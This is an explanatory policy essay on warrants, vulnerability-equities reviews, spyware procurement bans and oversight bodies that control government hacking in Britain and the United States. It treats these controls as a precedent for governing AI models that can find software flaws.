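# Controls on government hacking as a precedent for overseeing dual-use AI

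## Government hacking, dual-use capability and the four controls

Government hacking is covert access by a state body to a device, account or network without the user's consent. UK law calls it equipment interference, and the UK government's *Equipment Interference Code of Practice* (2025) defines "equipment" broadly enough to include phones, watches, cars, household appliances and memory sticks. Police forces hack to gather evidence, intelligence agencies to follow spies and terrorists, and armed forces to support their operations. Without lawful authority, much of this could be a crime, for example under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990. Democracies have tried to limit government hacking through warrants, reviews of what to do with software flaws, bans on buying certain spyware, and oversight bodies. Some of these governments must now decide what to do about AI models that can find software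 flaws themselves.

### How a state hack works

A hack usually starts from a vulnerability, a weakness that lets an outsider do something the system should not allow. *Lawful Hacking* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2014) counts both defects in code and unchanged factory passwords as vulnerabilities. One common defect, the buffer overflow, occurs when a program accepts more input than it has memory set aside for. The paper compares this to a clerk copying a name so long that it runs out of its box and into the part of the form reserved for officials. A zero-day is a vulnerability that is unknown to the software's maker and has no fix.

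An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw to gain access. A hack often needs more than one. Browsers and PDF viewers, for example, tend to run in a "sandbox", a confined space with few privileges. An intruder who enters through the browser may need a second exploit to get out of the sandbox and a third to gain control of the system before they can record a call in another program. *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* (2025), a German paper on access to encrypted communications, explains that an exploit against one app normally gives access to that app's data, while an exploit against the operating system gives access to the data of every app on the phone.

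Once in, the exploit runs a payload. In a surveillance operation, this is typically spyware, which is software placed secretly on a device to extract its data or watch its user. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. *Experience Report on the Challenges and Opportunities in Securing Smartphones* (2022) describes an attack in which Pegasus used a zero-day in WhatsApp. The attack needed only an unanswered call or message, after which the spyware ran in the background. Pegasus has been found on the phones of activists and journalists, as Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* recounts, so the paper's claim that it leaves no trace at all is too strong.

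Commercial spyware is spyware that a company sells. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) defines it as a complete software suite that gives its user remote access to a computer without consent, to take content from it, record sound or video, or track its location. Because the suite is complete, an agency that buys one does not need staff who can find flaws or write exploits.

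In the next stage, extraction, the spyware sends out stored messages, photographs, passwords as the user types them, or sound from the microphone. In the analysis stage that follows, officers or their software search this data for anything relevant to the case. A phone holds messages from everyone who wrote to its owner, so the data nearly always includes information about people whom nobody suspects. Intrusion on the privacy of people who are not the target is called collateral intrusion.

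Some operations skip the early stages and need no zero-day or spyware. An officer can copy the contents of an unattended phone or log in with the owner's password, both of which the UK code lists as simple forms of equipment interference. Corvin (2026) reports in *German police read WhatsApp messages without cracking encryption* that German police have read WhatsApp and Signal messages through linked devices, a feature that lets one account run on several machines.

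### Who hacks, and why encryption made it attractive

Government hacking extends beyond intelligence services and the police. In Britain, the bodies that hack include the three intelligence services (MI5, SIS and GCHQ), Defence Intelligence, the police, immigration and customs officers, and the Competition and Markets Authority. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) acknowledged in April 2026 that it uses spyware, and the FBI tested Pegasus in 2020 and 2021. Many such bodies buy their tools. Dutch police used a commercial tool in the great majority of their hacking cases, according to the Venice Commission's *Report on a rule of law and human rights compliant regulation*, a survey of spyware laws by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law.

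Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) estimated in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought spyware in the previous decade, as reported in The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. Its 2026 estimate is about 100, but that covers countries with access to spyware and intrusion tools, whether or not they bought them, so comparing the two figures does not give a reliable growth rate.

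Encryption explains much of the demand for government hacking. A wiretap used to be a recorder attached to a pair of telephone wires. Digital exchanges made that harder, so Congress passed a law in 1994 requiring American phone companies to build a wiretap interface into their switches. Calls and messages then moved online, to thousands of providers, some abroad and many outside that law. End-to-end encryption made interception harder still, because only the devices at the two ends hold the keys, and a provider that receives a court order has no readable messages to hand over. The messages are still readable on the phone itself, which gives agencies a reason to hack it. ICE gave this reason for its spyware, citing terrorist groups' use of encrypted platforms.

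Governments could instead order the company to provide access. Bellovin and colleagues argue against this because an access point for the police is a new flaw that others will find. They cite the "Athens Affair", in which unknown intruders used the wiretap function built into a Greek phone network to listen to the prime minister. Since flaws exist anyway, they would rather have the police use those under strict rules. They take seriously the risk that this would give the police an interest in flaws staying open.

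Anderson (2023), in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, describes hacking as a partial alternative to wiretapping, one that improving device security makes harder. Anderson also expected larger police forces to want commercial hacking tools that only specialised units had used before.

### What makes a capability dual-use

A capability is dual-use when the same specific power can both protect and harm, so that banning it outright would also remove the protection. Ransomware written to lock a hospital's files is not dual-use, because it protects nobody and a state can ban it without losing anything useful. A laptop is not dual-use in this sense either, even though criminals use laptops and a ban would be very harmful. A laptop is a general tool that gives its user no special power to break into anything, and the harm comes from what somebody does with it.

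Much of the dispute over spyware is about what "protective" means. Spyware makes no device safer, so it is protective only if the word also covers catching traffickers and terrorists. That wider meaning is the one to use, because warrants for hacking make sense only under it. *Spyware and state abuse* (2025), by the digital-rights network EDRi, concludes that a full ban is the only approach compatible with human rights. A text for PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, would instead allow tools like Pegasus as a last resort against genuine and serious threats. Someone who accepts that spyware sometimes protects people can still support a ban if they think the abuse outweighs the protection.

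An exploit is dual-use even in the narrow sense. Defenders run exploits against their own systems to prove that a flaw is real and to check that the fix works. The US order exempts testing, research and cybersecurity work from its ban, and *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) records similar exemptions in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between states on export controls, for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. But the defensive value depends on someone telling the software's maker about the flaw. An agency that wants to go on using a flaw has to keep it secret at least for a while, and everyone else who runs the same software stays exposed in the meantime.

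A phone-extraction kit copies the contents of a phone that the examiner has in hand. Police use these kits on suspects' phones. Examiners can also use them, with the owner's consent, to recover evidence for a crime victim or to look for spyware. The same kit can copy a journalist's phone at a border. The kit is therefore dual-use, but the US spyware order does not cover it, because the order applies only to access over a network to a computer that the tool's user does not possess.

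The clearest case of dual-use capability is an AI model that finds software flaws, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Finding a flaw is the same work whether the finder means to report it or to attack with it. *Hacking with AI*, a study by the Atlantic Council's digital research lab (DFRLab), observed that the code and text a hacker wants from a model look much like what other users want, which makes it hard to block one without the other. That observation is less dated than the study's tests of what models could do in 2023. Also in 2023, the US government adopted the label "dual-use foundation models" in an order since revoked. An important difference between a model and an exploit is that an exploit loses most of its value once users install the fix, whereas a model can find another flaw.

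### The four controls

The four controls apply at different stages of a hack. Prior authorisation is approval that an agency must obtain before it intrudes, usually a warrant issued or confirmed by a judge. It governs access to the device and, through its terms, what the agency may extract. An equities review is a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw so that its maker can fix it, or to keep it for hacking. The US federal version is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The review covers only the flaw, and often happens before anyone has picked a target. A procurement ban stops public bodies from buying or using a class of product, so it affects exploits and spyware from outside suppliers. The US order is a conditional ban. It forbids operational use of commercial spyware only where an agency finds significant risks to national security or of misuse by foreigners. An oversight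 body is an institution outside the hacking agency that approves, inspects or investigates its work. It can in principle examine every stage, including analysis, though much of what it examines has already happened.

An officer who logs in with a stolen password uses no secret flaw and buys no spyware, so neither the equities review nor the procurement ban applies. The controls also do little to cover analysis, because whoever approves a warrant has to judge proportionality, whether the intrusion is no greater than its aim justifies, before anyone knows what is on the phone.

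### When a check is democratic

A control on government hacking may work well and still be purely internal to the government. It is a democratic check when it rests on public law, the person who decides is independent of the agency that wants to hack, a legislature receives reports on its use, and people affected by the hacking can obtain a remedy. The Venice Commission's survey asked its members about much the same points, and also whether states notify the people they have hacked, since people who never learn of a hack can hardly complain about it. The NCSC promotes looser principles for commercial hacking tools under the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. These headings alone don't specify who decides or what a victim can claim.

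Britain meets the conditions on paper. The powers come from an Act of Parliament and a published code. Ministers issue warrants to the intelligence services, and police chiefs issue them to their own officers. Neither arrangement is independent, so the Act also requires approval by a Judicial Commissioner. A parliamentary committee with access to secret material oversees the intelligence services. Complaints go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil-liberties group, reported that in November 2026 the tribunal forced the government to confirm that it had ordered Apple to break encryption for UK users. Two other campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, brought the challenge, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. The order was a demand on a company rather than a hack, but the same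 tribunal hears complaints about both. Confirming the order falls short of redress, but an order is hard to contest when the government will not admit to it.

The US spyware order does worse by this measure. It is public, but each agency judges for itself whether a product is too risky, and the reports go to the president's national security adviser. Members of Congress had to write to ask what ICE was doing. The reply, in April 2026, confirmed that the agency's acting director had approved the use of spyware but did not name the product.

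### Hacking as a precedent

These governments write the rules for tools that they increasingly want to use themselves. A US presidential memo of August 2026 lets law enforcement run offensive cyber operations against criminal networks abroad and bring in contractors (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump signs memo letting US agencies hack transnational crime groups*). Larson (2026), in *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, found that the memo gives little detail about what private firms might do. Germany is considering powers to "hack back", or break into an attacker's own systems. Ruf (2026), in *Germany's Proposed Hack-Back Powers and Outsourced Surveillance Are Testing Constitutional Limits*, warns that German intelligence services could then take secret action as well as conduct surveillance.

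The same double role has appeared in AI. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a US directive of June 2026 calls for closer partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies, and tells the agencies to protect frontier models, the most capable of their time, from foreign adversaries. This makes the government both a customer for the models and their guardian, and any limits it sets on them may also bind its own agencies. Government hacking offers a longer record of how controls work under such a conflict of interest, though it is unclear how much of that record applies to AI.

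"Precedent" here means evidence by analogy. No court or legislature dealing with AI has to follow what was done about spyware, and the evidence is only as strong as the similarity between the cases. If, for example, an oversight body missed abuses because the agency it inspected chose which files to show it, that is a reason to expect the same failure where an AI developer or a ministry chooses what its inspectors see, but not where the inspectors can search the logs themselves.

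## What a warrant for hacking can and cannot limit

Full prior authorisation has six parts. Someone independent of the agency makes the decision, and the approval names a target, states a purpose and expires after a fixed time. The decision-maker must also find the intrusion necessary for that purpose and proportionate to it. Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* has some version of all six. Britain also publishes how many applications succeed and fail, so it is a useful case for judging what the approval achieves.

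### From application to warrant

A detective who wants to read the messages on a suspected drug trafficker's phone applies to the head of the force, usually a chief constable, for a targeted equipment interference warrant. The chief must consider the hack necessary to prevent or detect serious crime and proportionate to that aim, and must be satisfied that the force has proper arrangements for storing, sharing and destroying what it collects. Police chiefs can also issue a warrant to prevent death or injury.

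A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews the chief's decision. The commissioners work within the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects the agencies. They apply the principles of judicial review, which courts use when somebody challenges a government decision. Broadly, the judge asks whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether he or she would have made the same one. The Act also requires commissioners to look closely enough to meet its general duties on privacy, which seems to demand more than a light check. Even so, they start from the chief's conclusion. A commissioner who refuses must give the chief written reasons, and the chief can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to decide again.

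With approval, the chief can issue the warrant. It names or describes the suspect, the officer who will receive the warrant, the type of equipment and what the police may do to that equipment. The Scottish Government's *Equipment interference code of practice*, for example, allows the officer to be described by position, provided that the officer is accountable for carrying out the warrant. The warrant lasts six months, and to renew it the chief must make a new decision and a commissioner must approve it again. It covers messages stored on the phone but not listening to a call in progress, which normally requires an interception warrant.

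A Secretary of State usually makes the first decision on whether MI5, SIS or GCHQ may hack, and must make it personally. The permitted grounds are national security, serious crime, and economic well-being where national security is also at stake. Defence Intelligence also needs a minister's approval, and can hack only for national security. The government calls this arrangement the "double lock", which a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament (2025) defines as approval by a Secretary of State and then by a Judicial Commissioner.

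The police, the National Crime Agency (NCA), customs and immigration officers, and the Competition and Markets Authority do not normally need a minister to approve their warrants. Each warrant still requires two decisions, but the head of the applicant's own organisation makes the first. Politicians are an exception. If police want an MP's messages, the Secretary of State must approve, and can do so only with the Prime Minister's agreement.

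Few people want politicians choosing whose phones the police search, which is a good reason to leave ministers out of ordinary policing. That reason is weaker when the phone is abroad, because a discovered hack can cause a diplomatic dispute that a chief constable is in no position to handle. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) reports that the office raised the lack of ministerial oversight of such hacking with the Home Office, and that guidance now addresses the risk.

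In an urgent case, the minister or police chief can issue a warrant without waiting for a judicial commissioner, who must then approve or reject it within three working days. If the commissioner rejects it, the hacking must stop as soon as is practicable, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it has collected. But whatever the agency did before the rejection remains lawful. In 2024, 565 of the 3,028 targeted equipment interference warrants were urgent, so for nearly one in five, the hacking could begin before the commissioner's decision.

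### What a refusal rate can show

IPCO initially reported just under 360,000 authorisations across all powers for 2023, with few refusals. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) corrected that figure to 337,615 after finding potential double-counting. It gave a total of 363,656 for 2024, almost 8% more than the corrected 2023 figure.

These totals are a poor measure of hacking, because about 95% of the 2024 authorisations were for communications data, such as who called whom and when. IPCO's staff decide most of those applications without a judge. The judges' decisions on hacking are a much smaller group, shown here with interception for comparison.

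| Warrant, 2024 | Considered by a commissioner | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted equipment interference | 3,036 | 3,028 | 8 |
| Bulk equipment interference | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Targeted examination of material from bulk equipment interference | 105 | 105 | 0 |
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 3,058 | 1 |

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* separately covers bulk equipment interference, which is wide-scale hacking by the intelligence services, aimed mainly at people overseas. Commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, including eight for targeted hacking, or about 0.26% of targeted hacking applications. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) had taken the low number of refusals in 2023 as a sign of careful applicants and rigorous commissioners, though critics of such systems would conclude that the judges approve almost anything.

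A worked example shows why the rate cannot settle this. Suppose that judges receive 1,000 applications and refuse 3. If judges never refuse a sound application, then:

refusals = applications × share that are unsound × share of the unsound ones that judges catch

Suppose two countries each receive 1,000 applications for hacking warrants. In the first, agency lawyers remove nearly all the weak cases before they reach a judge, so only 3 applications are unsound, and the judges refuse all 3. In the second, agencies don't screen their applications, and 100 are unsound. The judges there trust the applicants and refuse only 3, so they approve 97 hacks that they should have refused. Both countries report a refusal rate of 0.3%. The rate depends on both how many unsound applications reach the judges and what share of them the judges catch, so neither can be worked out from the rate alone.

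Strict judges can even lead to a low refusal rate, because applicants stop sending vague applications once they know these will fail. So a rise in refusals could mean that agencies are sending weaker applications, that judges have become stricter, or both.

Other evidence, such as how often judges send applications back, could distinguish the two countries. IPCO's figures on communications data show how much scrutiny a count of refusals can miss. In 2024 its staff rejected 65 applications outright but returned 29,129 for more work, about 9% of all decisions. Doubts about necessity were the most common reason. For the more intrusive powers, commissioners asked applicants for clarification in 93 cases, and most then gave enough information or revised the application so that it could pass. That is seven times the number of refusals, so the refusal rate clearly leaves out some scrutiny. But the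 93 cases are little more than 1% of the roughly 7,200 applications that commissioners considered, and IPCO does not say how many concerned hacking.

Counting the conditions that judges attach to their approvals would also show what the judges add. If a judge approves a hack but limits it to one messaging account instead of the whole phone, the published table would record a plain approval, even though the judge changed the outcome.

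The most direct evidence would be approvals that later turned out to be wrong. IPCO found no serious errors in 2024, but this is weak evidence about the judges because its statistics count only mistakes by public authorities, such as exceeding what a warrant allowed. They don't count a commissioner's approval of a weak application. A better test would be to have a second commissioner decide a sample of approved applications afresh, without seeing the first result.

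The judges' workload is also relevant, although it proves nothing by itself. In October 2024 IPCO reduced the number of commissioners from 15 to 13, each working 80 days a year. At the 2024 level of demand, each commissioner would handle about seven applications per working day, besides helping with inspections. That may be plenty of time if most applications are routine, but it would not be much for a judge trying to understand an unfamiliar hacking tool.

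### How precisely a warrant must name its target

Naming a target in a warrant is supposed to stop officers from deciding for themselves whom to search. This works well for a phone with one user but less well for a shared device, because the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* covers equipment that a person owns, uses or merely possesses. If a suspect borrows a daughter's tablet, a warrant naming the suspect can cover the tablet and the daughter's messages on it. The commissioner can weigh this harm when judging proportionality, and the warrant can limit what officers copy. Defenders of warrants can also fairly point out that the police search shared houses under ordinary search warrants, though a tablet may hold years of private conversations that people would not leave out at home.

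A warrant is even harder to limit when the target is a server with thousands of users. In 2020 the NCA applied for a targeted equipment interference warrant to hack EncroChat, an encrypted communications platform. The Act allows one warrant to cover many people's equipment if the hack serves "a single investigation or operation". People challenging the warrant argued that the EncroChat hack did not, and that the NCA should have obtained an interception warrant.

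The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected the challenge, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. The court saw no legal error in treating the hack as a single operation, partly because its limits matched those of the French authorities' work on the platform. It also let the Tribunal rely on evidence that, at the time, the NCA had judged almost all use of EncroChat to be criminal. That assessment mattered a great deal because a single investigation could also include a system used almost entirely by innocent people, such as the email server at a hospital where one suspect works. The Act's categories would not clearly rule out hacking that server, so protection for its users would depend on the judge's view of proportionality.

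The third hard case is the general warrant, which authorises action against everyone who fits a description and leaves officers to decide who does. Privacy International challenged the British government's use of such warrants for hacking. According to Privacy International's *Victory at the High Court against the government's use of 'general warrants'*, the government argued that one warrant could in principle cover every mobile phone in a UK city. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepted general warrants in February 2016. The High Court reversed this on 8 January 2021, after a separate dispute over whether it could review the Tribunal's decisions (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2022).

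The case concerned section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets a minister authorise action against "specified" property. UK Human Rights Blog's *General Warrants to Hack Computers Unlawful* (2021) explains that the court relied on English judges' hostility to general warrants since the eighteenth century, and on the assumption that Parliament does not mean to override a basic right unless it says so clearly. Section 5 did not say so clearly, so a warrant under it must specify whose property, or which property, officers may interfere with, and not leave the choice to them.

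The court's test is whether a warrant leaves officers to decide whom it covers, regardless of how many people it affects. A warrant for any device used by anyone on a list of Syrian diplomats would pass. So could one for every device in an internet café or along a whole street, if it were necessary and proportionate, and the court did not rule out a warrant for all of Birmingham. A warrant for the phone of "any person conspiring to commit acts of terrorism" would fail, even if there were only three such people, because officers would have to decide who they were.

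The ruling matters less for new hacking warrants because the 2016 Act is worded differently. The Act allows warrants for a group of people who "carry on a particular activity", and for equipment that is being, or may be, used for such an activity. A warrant for a group must name or describe as many people as is reasonably practicable, while a warrant for equipment used in an activity need only describe the activity and the type of equipment. The terrorism warrant that the High Court rejected might therefore fit the newer law, which contains the clear words that section 5 lacked. The warrant would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and the commissioner would still have to review it.

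IPCO's *Useful Definitions* calls any warrant with more than one subject a thematic warrant. Many name every subject, so they are harmless in this respect. There is also a sound argument for some that do not, because investigators may know that a gang is holding a hostage before they know who its members are, and a strict requirement to name them would stop the investigators when speed matters most. It is hard to decide how far this reasoning extends. IPCO reviewed thematic warrants in 2023 because agencies were interpreting the Act's categories differently. It discussed the findings with the Home Office and the agencies in 2024, and was still waiting for the Home Office's further views when it wrote its annual report.

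Ministers also still issue warrants under the 1994 Act, which does not require a Judicial Commissioner's approval. In 2024 they granted 436 under section 5 and 92 under section 7, which covers acts abroad by SIS and GCHQ. Both sections apply to much more than computers, and the totals do not show how many warrants, if any, involved hacking.

### What the judge is told

A judge can limit only what they understand. A hacking warrant permits the conduct it describes and any other conduct necessary to carry that out, so it matters a great deal whether the application explains, for example, that a tool copies deleted photographs or can switch on a microphone. The applicant, or the company that sold the tool, knows what it can do. The target would have every reason to ask about this but does not know that the application exists.

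Applications can be poor even for simpler equipment. In 2024 the prison service obtained an authorisation for intrusive surveillance, which is a separate power from hacking. IPCO found that the application did not clearly describe the equipment, did not specify where it would go, and did not address what would happen if it malfunctioned or somebody switched it on by accident. The Secretary of State had reportedly received some of this information in an oral briefing, but the rules require it in writing.

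Agencies have also given judges false information. In July 2026, IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) announced that an inquiry had found serious and systemic failures in MI5's conduct. The inquiry examined false evidence given to the High Court and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in proceedings about an MI5 agent. The case did not involve hacking, and it does not show that warrant applications are often false. But a commissioner considering a warrant has no opposing party to test the agency's account, as those courts did.

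Commissioners can, however, question the applicant and consult IPCO's inspectors, its lawyers and a panel of technology experts. They can also change what applicants must tell them. For example, an agreement with the United States lets British agencies request data directly from American companies. Some of these companies hold years of old messages, whereas an ordinary interception warrant covers up to six months of future messages. IPCO thought that MI5 was giving this difference too little thought, and MI5 argued that commissioners only had to consider the choice of person to target. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner used a legal power to make every agency state the period that its request for stored data covered. This filled a gap in what commissioners were told, but only after they had discovered it.

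### After the data has been collected

The warrant controls the collection of data much more tightly than its later use. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a warrant must state the target, the equipment and the conduct, but not how officers will search the data afterwards or what software they will use. The Act leaves the arrangements for keeping and sharing material to whoever issues the warrant, which for the police is the police chief. The commissioner must review necessity and proportionality but is not separately required to review those arrangements, which inspectors check later.

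Even a warrant's time limit depends on somebody acting on it. MI5 failed to remove its access to a covert camera when the authorisation ended. It then looked for similar mistakes and found ten more, in which cameras kept taking pictures after the authorisation expired or officers did not cancel the authorisation promptly. Spyware that keeps running after a warrant expires would create the same problem.

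Defenders of warrants can reply that this gap comes from how Parliament wrote the law, and that other parts of the same law already fill it. An intelligence service that has collected data under a bulk hacking warrant needs a further warrant to search the protected material for the communications or private information of somebody in the British Islands. Commissioners considered 105 of these targeted examination warrants in 2024 and approved them all. An agency that wants to keep confidential communications between a lawyer and client must also ask a commissioner, whatever power it used to obtain them. Commissioners refused only 3 of 144 such requests, but that rate is about eight times the refusal rate for targeted hacking. The refusals at least show that a judge can make a real decision after collection, when nobody has to guess what the hack will find. Extending this to every search of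 every phone would be slow and expensive, so the realistic question is which later uses are serious enough to need a second approval.

### Material from foreign partners

A British warrant also cannot control a hack by another country. GCHQ receives intelligence reports from foreign partners, including the other members of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Some contain confidential or legally privileged information. If GCHQ collected this information under its own warrant, it would have to notify a Judicial Commissioner or seek approval. When a partner sends it, the law requires neither, and whether GCHQ may receive and keep it is outside the Commissioner's remit.

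IPCO reported this as a possible regulatory gap, not as an abuse. GCHQ voluntarily refers such material to a commissioner and treats it like its own. Because GCHQ could end this practice without a vote in Parliament, the Commissioner has asked the government to put it into law, but the 2024 amendments to the Act did not.

The law offers some protection against an agency asking an ally to do what the agency may not do itself. In the EncroChat litigation, the Court of Appeal confirmed that certain requests to foreign authorities for help require a mutual assistance warrant. But Commissioners considered no such warrants in 2024, and the rule does not help when a partner sends material that nobody requested. By then the hack has already happened under another country's law. A British judge could still decide whether GCHQ may keep and use the results, and the Commissioner wants Parliament to provide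 that power for the most sensitive material.

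## Deciding whether to disclose or keep a software flaw

A hacking warrant protects the suspect and, to some extent, the people whose messages are on the suspect's phone. It does much less for the millions of other people whose software has the same flaw. An equities review brings their interests, at least in principle, into the decision to disclose or keep the flaw. An "equity" here is an agency's interest in the outcome. The National Security Agency (NSA), for example, has interests on both sides because it hacks foreign networks and helps protect American ones.

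The US government has used software flaws for hacking since at least the 1990s. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Columbia University researcher Jason Healey dates the first process for weighing different agencies' interests, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), to 2010. For several years, agencies largely did not follow it. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, recalls in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that only the NSA was reviewing its flaws, and that its reviews did not reach the National Security Council.

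The VEP remained secret until 2014, when researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. The government denied this and revealed a review process that favoured disclosure.

### How the board decides

The United States Government (2017) set out the current rules in a public charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*. The charter covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. If NSA analysts find one in a popular home router, the NSA must send the secretariat for this process a description of the flaw, the products it affects, and a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. The secretariat is part of the NSA, so an agency with a strong interest in keeping flaws also handles the paperwork for the other agencies.

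The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They then have five business days to declare an interest in the flaw and to agree or disagree with the recommendation. If the Department of Homeland Security objects because hospitals use the router, specialists from both sides try to reach a compromise. If they can't, the Equities Review Board considers the options.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense (which includes the NSA), Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the White House budget office. Nobody represents software makers or the public. Several members have mainly civilian concerns, but all work for the same president.

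The charter groups the board's questions under four headings. The defensive questions are how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. The operational questions are how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, policing or military work, and whether there is another way to get the same result. The other two headings cover how the government's relations with industry and with other countries would be affected if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

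Some of these questions are very hard to answer, and a government board has less information to work with than a software maker such as Microsoft. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and used to work at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to estimate the risk from its own flaws. The company may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but not how many other firms have built it into medical devices or cash machines.

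The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council. The router's maker cannot appeal because it does not know the flaw exists.

If the board decides to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally has seven business days to tell the software's maker. The board can also choose partial measures, such as warning selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it must reconsider every year until the government discloses the flaw or somebody else finds or fixes it. Evidence that criminals or foreign states are already exploiting the flaw triggers a faster review.

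Almost none of this is required by law. The statute on the VEP, reproduced on congress.wiki, requires reports to Congress, but it does not require the government to disclose any particular flaw or even to have the board. Intelligence agencies must tell the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they choose flaws for review. A president who wanted to keep more flaws could therefore change the default without a vote in Congress. Healey told Zero Day in early 2025 that he could easily imagine the Trump administration doing so.

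### Flaws that never reach the board

Paragraph 5.4 of the charter allows exclusions from the review, including for flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement and flaws that a foreign government shares on condition that the United States keeps them secret. Agencies must still report the exclusions to the board's chair, and Congress receives a classified count by category.

The exclusion for purchased flaws is harder to defend. As Zero Day explains, a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when the sale is not exclusive and it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. A flaw with several buyers is known to several parties, any of which might misuse it or lose control of it. The agreement is therefore a sign that there is strong reason to disclose the flaw, but it also exempts the flaw from review.

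The government can reply that without such agreements, sellers would sell their flaws to other buyers. The United States would then lose the capability, and the software would be no safer. This argument is fair for any single purchase but weaker as a defence of the general rule, because the US government is a large customer and could pay more for exclusive rights or for permission to disclose after a set time.

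An agency can also avoid the review by paying for access to a device without learning how the method works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. It later said it could not submit the method to the VEP because it had not bought the technical details. Commercial spyware raises the same problem on a larger scale because its customers don't need to know which flaws it exploits.

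### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The standard example in arguments for disclosure is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing system of Microsoft Windows. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained NSA tools and began publishing them in 2016. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the group published EternalBlue in April. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread between computers on its own. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

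The leak was one reason the government published the charter that November, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) described growing concern about the government's hoarding of exploits after it lost control of its tools.

EternalBlue shows that a government can lose control of a flaw through theft even if nobody else discovers it. It is less clear how much harm earlier disclosure would have prevented. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, and most victims were organisations that had not installed it. If the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, far more machines would probably have been safe by 2017, though some owners would still not have installed the fix.

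### What the official figures show

The government has published figures for only one year. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the United States disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were first submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The appendix lists the number that makers had since fixed as "unknown", because the intelligence agencies do not collect this information.

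The 2023 public appendix lacks one of the two figures the law requires, the number of disclosed flaws known to have been fixed. Senator Ron Wyden published the appendix after receiving it from ODNI. Zero Day reported that ODNI should also have produced appendices going back to 2018, but had made only this one available. No count for a later year appears to be public.

The ten reconsiderations are mildly encouraging because they suggest the board sometimes changes its mind about a flaw it has kept. But the appendix does not show how long the board kept these flaws or why it later disclosed them. If it disclosed them because someone else had started to exploit them, knowing that would give the public useful evidence of how often other people find the flaws the government keeps.

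The largest gap is the number of flaws that the government kept. Officials have claimed for years that the process discloses more than 90%, and Lincoln Daily News reported that the NSA's figure in 2015 was 91%. If the 29 first submissions disclosed in 2023 were 91% of the new flaws that the board considered, it considered about 32 and kept 3. But the published figures are also consistent with the board having considered 290 and kept 261.

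Even an accurate rate of 91% could be misleading. A former White House official told the same outlet it was reasonable to assume that the NSA had already used many of those flaws before disclosing them. An agency that used every flaw for five years before reporting it could, in the long run, claim to disclose 100% of its flaws, even though it had left the public exposed to each one in the meantime. The rate also excludes any flaws that never reached the board, and a minor bug in an obscure program counts as much as EternalBlue.

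A more useful report would give the number of flaws kept, how long the government had held each one, and how many someone else later found. The government could publish these figures without identifying any flaw. Officials might object that a rival could infer the size of the American stockpile, but publishing wide ranges a few years late would reduce that risk.

### The arithmetic of keeping a flaw

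The case for keeping a flaw depends heavily on how soon other people will find it. Keeping it does not harm the public if nobody else ever finds or steals it. But if others are likely to find it next month, the government gains a few weeks of access and leaves everyone exposed to the next attacker.

Let *p* be the probability that somebody else finds a given flaw in a year. If *p* stays the same each year, the probability that the flaw is still exclusive after *t* years is:

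(1 − *p*)^*t*

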